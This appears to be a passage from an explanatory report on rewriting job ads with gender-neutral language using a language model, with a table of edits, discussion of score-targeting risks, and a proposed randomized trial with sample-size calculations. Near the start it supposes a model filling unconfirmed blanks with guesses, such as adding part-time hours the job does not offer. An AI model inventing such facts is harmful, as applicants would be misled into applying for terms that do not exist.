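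| Revision | What the model can do | What the employer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| "Ambitious" to "motivated" | Make the change | Whether the new word still fits the job |
| "Independently" to "on your own" | Make the change | Whether technicians really do work alone |
| Remove the preferred qualifications | Point out that they are optional | Whether they would give an applicant an advantage |
| "Competitive salary" to $61,000 | Ask for the figure and leave a blank | The salary |
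| "Flexible hours" to a four-day week | Ask what "flexible" means | The hours and the on-call schedule |

A model must not fill these blanks with guesses. If the company asks for an ad that appeals to more women, the model might add part-time hours because such ads often mention them. Women who need those hours would then apply for a job that doesn't offer them. The company can reduce this risk by entering the pay, hours and requirements in a form, telling the model to use only those facts, and refusing to publish an ad with blanks.

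### Whether the words are worth editing

Replacing words is still worth doing for even a small chance of attracting a few more women, because it takes so little time. If the company's 1,000 applicants come from 20 ads and someone spends five minutes checking the edits to each ad, the work takes less than two hours a year.

There is also little evidence that neutral words put men off. In He and Kang's laboratory experiment, men as a whole found the edited ad no less appealing, and more men applied to the investment firm after the edit. Adding feminine-coded words is riskier, since the men in one of Gaucher and colleagues' experiments slightly preferred the masculine ads.

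Where the law requires neutral job titles and pronouns, compliance is a good reason to correct them, but it is a much weaker reason to replace words like "ambitious".

Kang and He call the edit a starting point and hope it will make employers think about what they value and whether their ads express it. Employers are less likely to do that when software replaces the words automatically. In the elevator ad, the model can change "ambitious" to "motivated" before anyone has asked whether a technician needs to be either.

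The main risk is that neutral ratings make the problem appear solved when it isn't. The company could announce that all its ads are now rated neutral while women still make up 20 percent of its applicants. Managers might then put off harder changes, such as publishing pay or rearranging shifts.

A target based on the score would make this worse. Gender Decoder would rate the version of the elevator ad with synonyms neutral and the version that states the salary and hours masculine, because the latter still contains three masculine-coded words. A manager judged by the score would publish the less informative ad. The company can keep the edit if it likes the result, but it should judge its recruitment by how many women and men apply.

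### A trial of model-written ads

A trial should begin once the model has drafted an ad and the employer has confirmed the facts. Software would then randomly assign the draft to be published either unchanged or with its gender-coded words replaced. A second random draw could determine whether the ad states the job's pay and hours. This draw would change only how much information the ad gives, since the job's actual terms must stay the same. The two draws give four versions, and every ad helps to measure the effects of both changes. Where the law requires neutral titles or stated pay, every version would have to include them.

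Researchers should also check how much the edit changed the text. At Get on Board, the average unedited ad had 2.85 gendered words, and editing removed about 1.2 of them. If a current model's drafts contain hardly any gender-coded words, finding no effect would show only that there was little to correct.

#### Varying how many ads are edited

To learn what happens when neutral wording becomes the default, a platform or vendor would have to vary the proportion of edited ads. It could divide its ads into markets, such as electrical jobs in Columbus, and randomly choose whether to edit 10, 50 or 90 percent of the ads in each.

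Comparing edited and unedited ads in markets with 10 percent edited would show what one employer gains by acting alone. Comparing edited ads in the 90 percent markets with unedited ads in the 10 percent markets would show what happens when nearly everyone uses the edit. Get on Board used a separate coin toss for each ad, which rarely produced very high or low proportions of edited ads among ads with many neighbors. Setting the proportion in advance would produce them.

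This design may not show whether the additional applicants would otherwise have applied for other jobs. Del Carpio and Fujiwara suggest that researchers could find out by showing many edited ads to some job seekers and few to others, then counting all the applications each group sends. They warn that this would be difficult on a real platform.

#### Counting applicants and hires

The researchers should report the numbers of female and male applicants separately, as well as the female share. First names worked well for inferring gender at Get on Board, where only 1.6 percent of applicants had a name that was hard to classify, compared with 15 percent at the Canadian investment firm. Where names are less reliable, applicants could answer a voluntary question about gender, and the employer could hide the answers from the people making hiring decisions.

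The trial should also follow applicants until someone gets the job, because the firm in Malawi that advertised specifically to women hired fewer of them. Employers would have to agree in advance to record their decisions, since many employers on Get on Board didn't sort applicants on the platform, although they could. Of the 2,201 ads, 1,714 had usable data on which applicants weren't rejected, 774 on which were selected, and fewer than a quarter on which were hired. Among ads with few edited neighbors, editing raised women's share of the candidates who weren't rejected by 4.3 percentage points. The data on hires were too sparse for a precise estimate.

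#### How many applicants the trial needs

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of applicants needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change:

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the original female share and *d* is the change. For a rise from 20 to 24 percent, *n* is 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.04², or 1,600 applicants with unedited ads and another 1,600 with edited ones. A one-point change is a quarter as large, so it requires 16 times as many applicants, or 25,600 in each group.

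These figures treat applicants as independent. But people who answer the same ad are all responding to the same job, so they provide less information than the same number of independent applicants. Statisticians call this clustering, and it also occurs among people who applied to the investment firm in the same month.

In the Get on Board results, with 47 applicants per ad and an average female share of 14.6 percent, chance alone would give the ads' shares a standard deviation of about 5 points, but the published standard error implies about 16. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it was about ten times as large as chance alone would produce, and a trial with similar ads would need about ten times as many applicants.

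| Change to detect | Independent applicants | Clustering triples the number | Clustering multiplies it by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 24% | 1,600 (34 ads) | 4,800 (102 ads) | 16,000 (340 ads) |
| 20% to 22% | 6,400 (136 ads) | 19,200 (409 ads) | 64,000 (1,362 ads) |
| 20% to 21% | 25,600 (545 ads) | 76,800 (1,634 ads) | 256,000 (5,447 ads) |

The numbers are ads per group, with 47 applicants per ad. Ten may be too high, because some ads at Get on Board had few applicants and their shares varied a lot by chance. Researchers could also use fewer ads by pairing ads for similar jobs and editing one from each pair. Comparing whole markets would require more ads, since applicants in the same market have even more in common.

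Changes in hiring are harder to detect. If employers hired 2 percent of applicants, each group of 16,000 applicants would produce 320 hires. That is enough to detect a change of about 9 percentage points in women's share of hires, so the trial could reveal serious harm but would probably miss a small benefit.

A company with 1,000 applicants a year would need more than three years to test for a four-point change even if clustering didn't matter, and about 32 years if clustering multiplied the number of applicants needed by ten. Large job platforms and software vendors handle enough ads to finish the test much sooner. A vendor whose model already replaces gender-coded words could start by leaving a random half of its drafts uncorrected.
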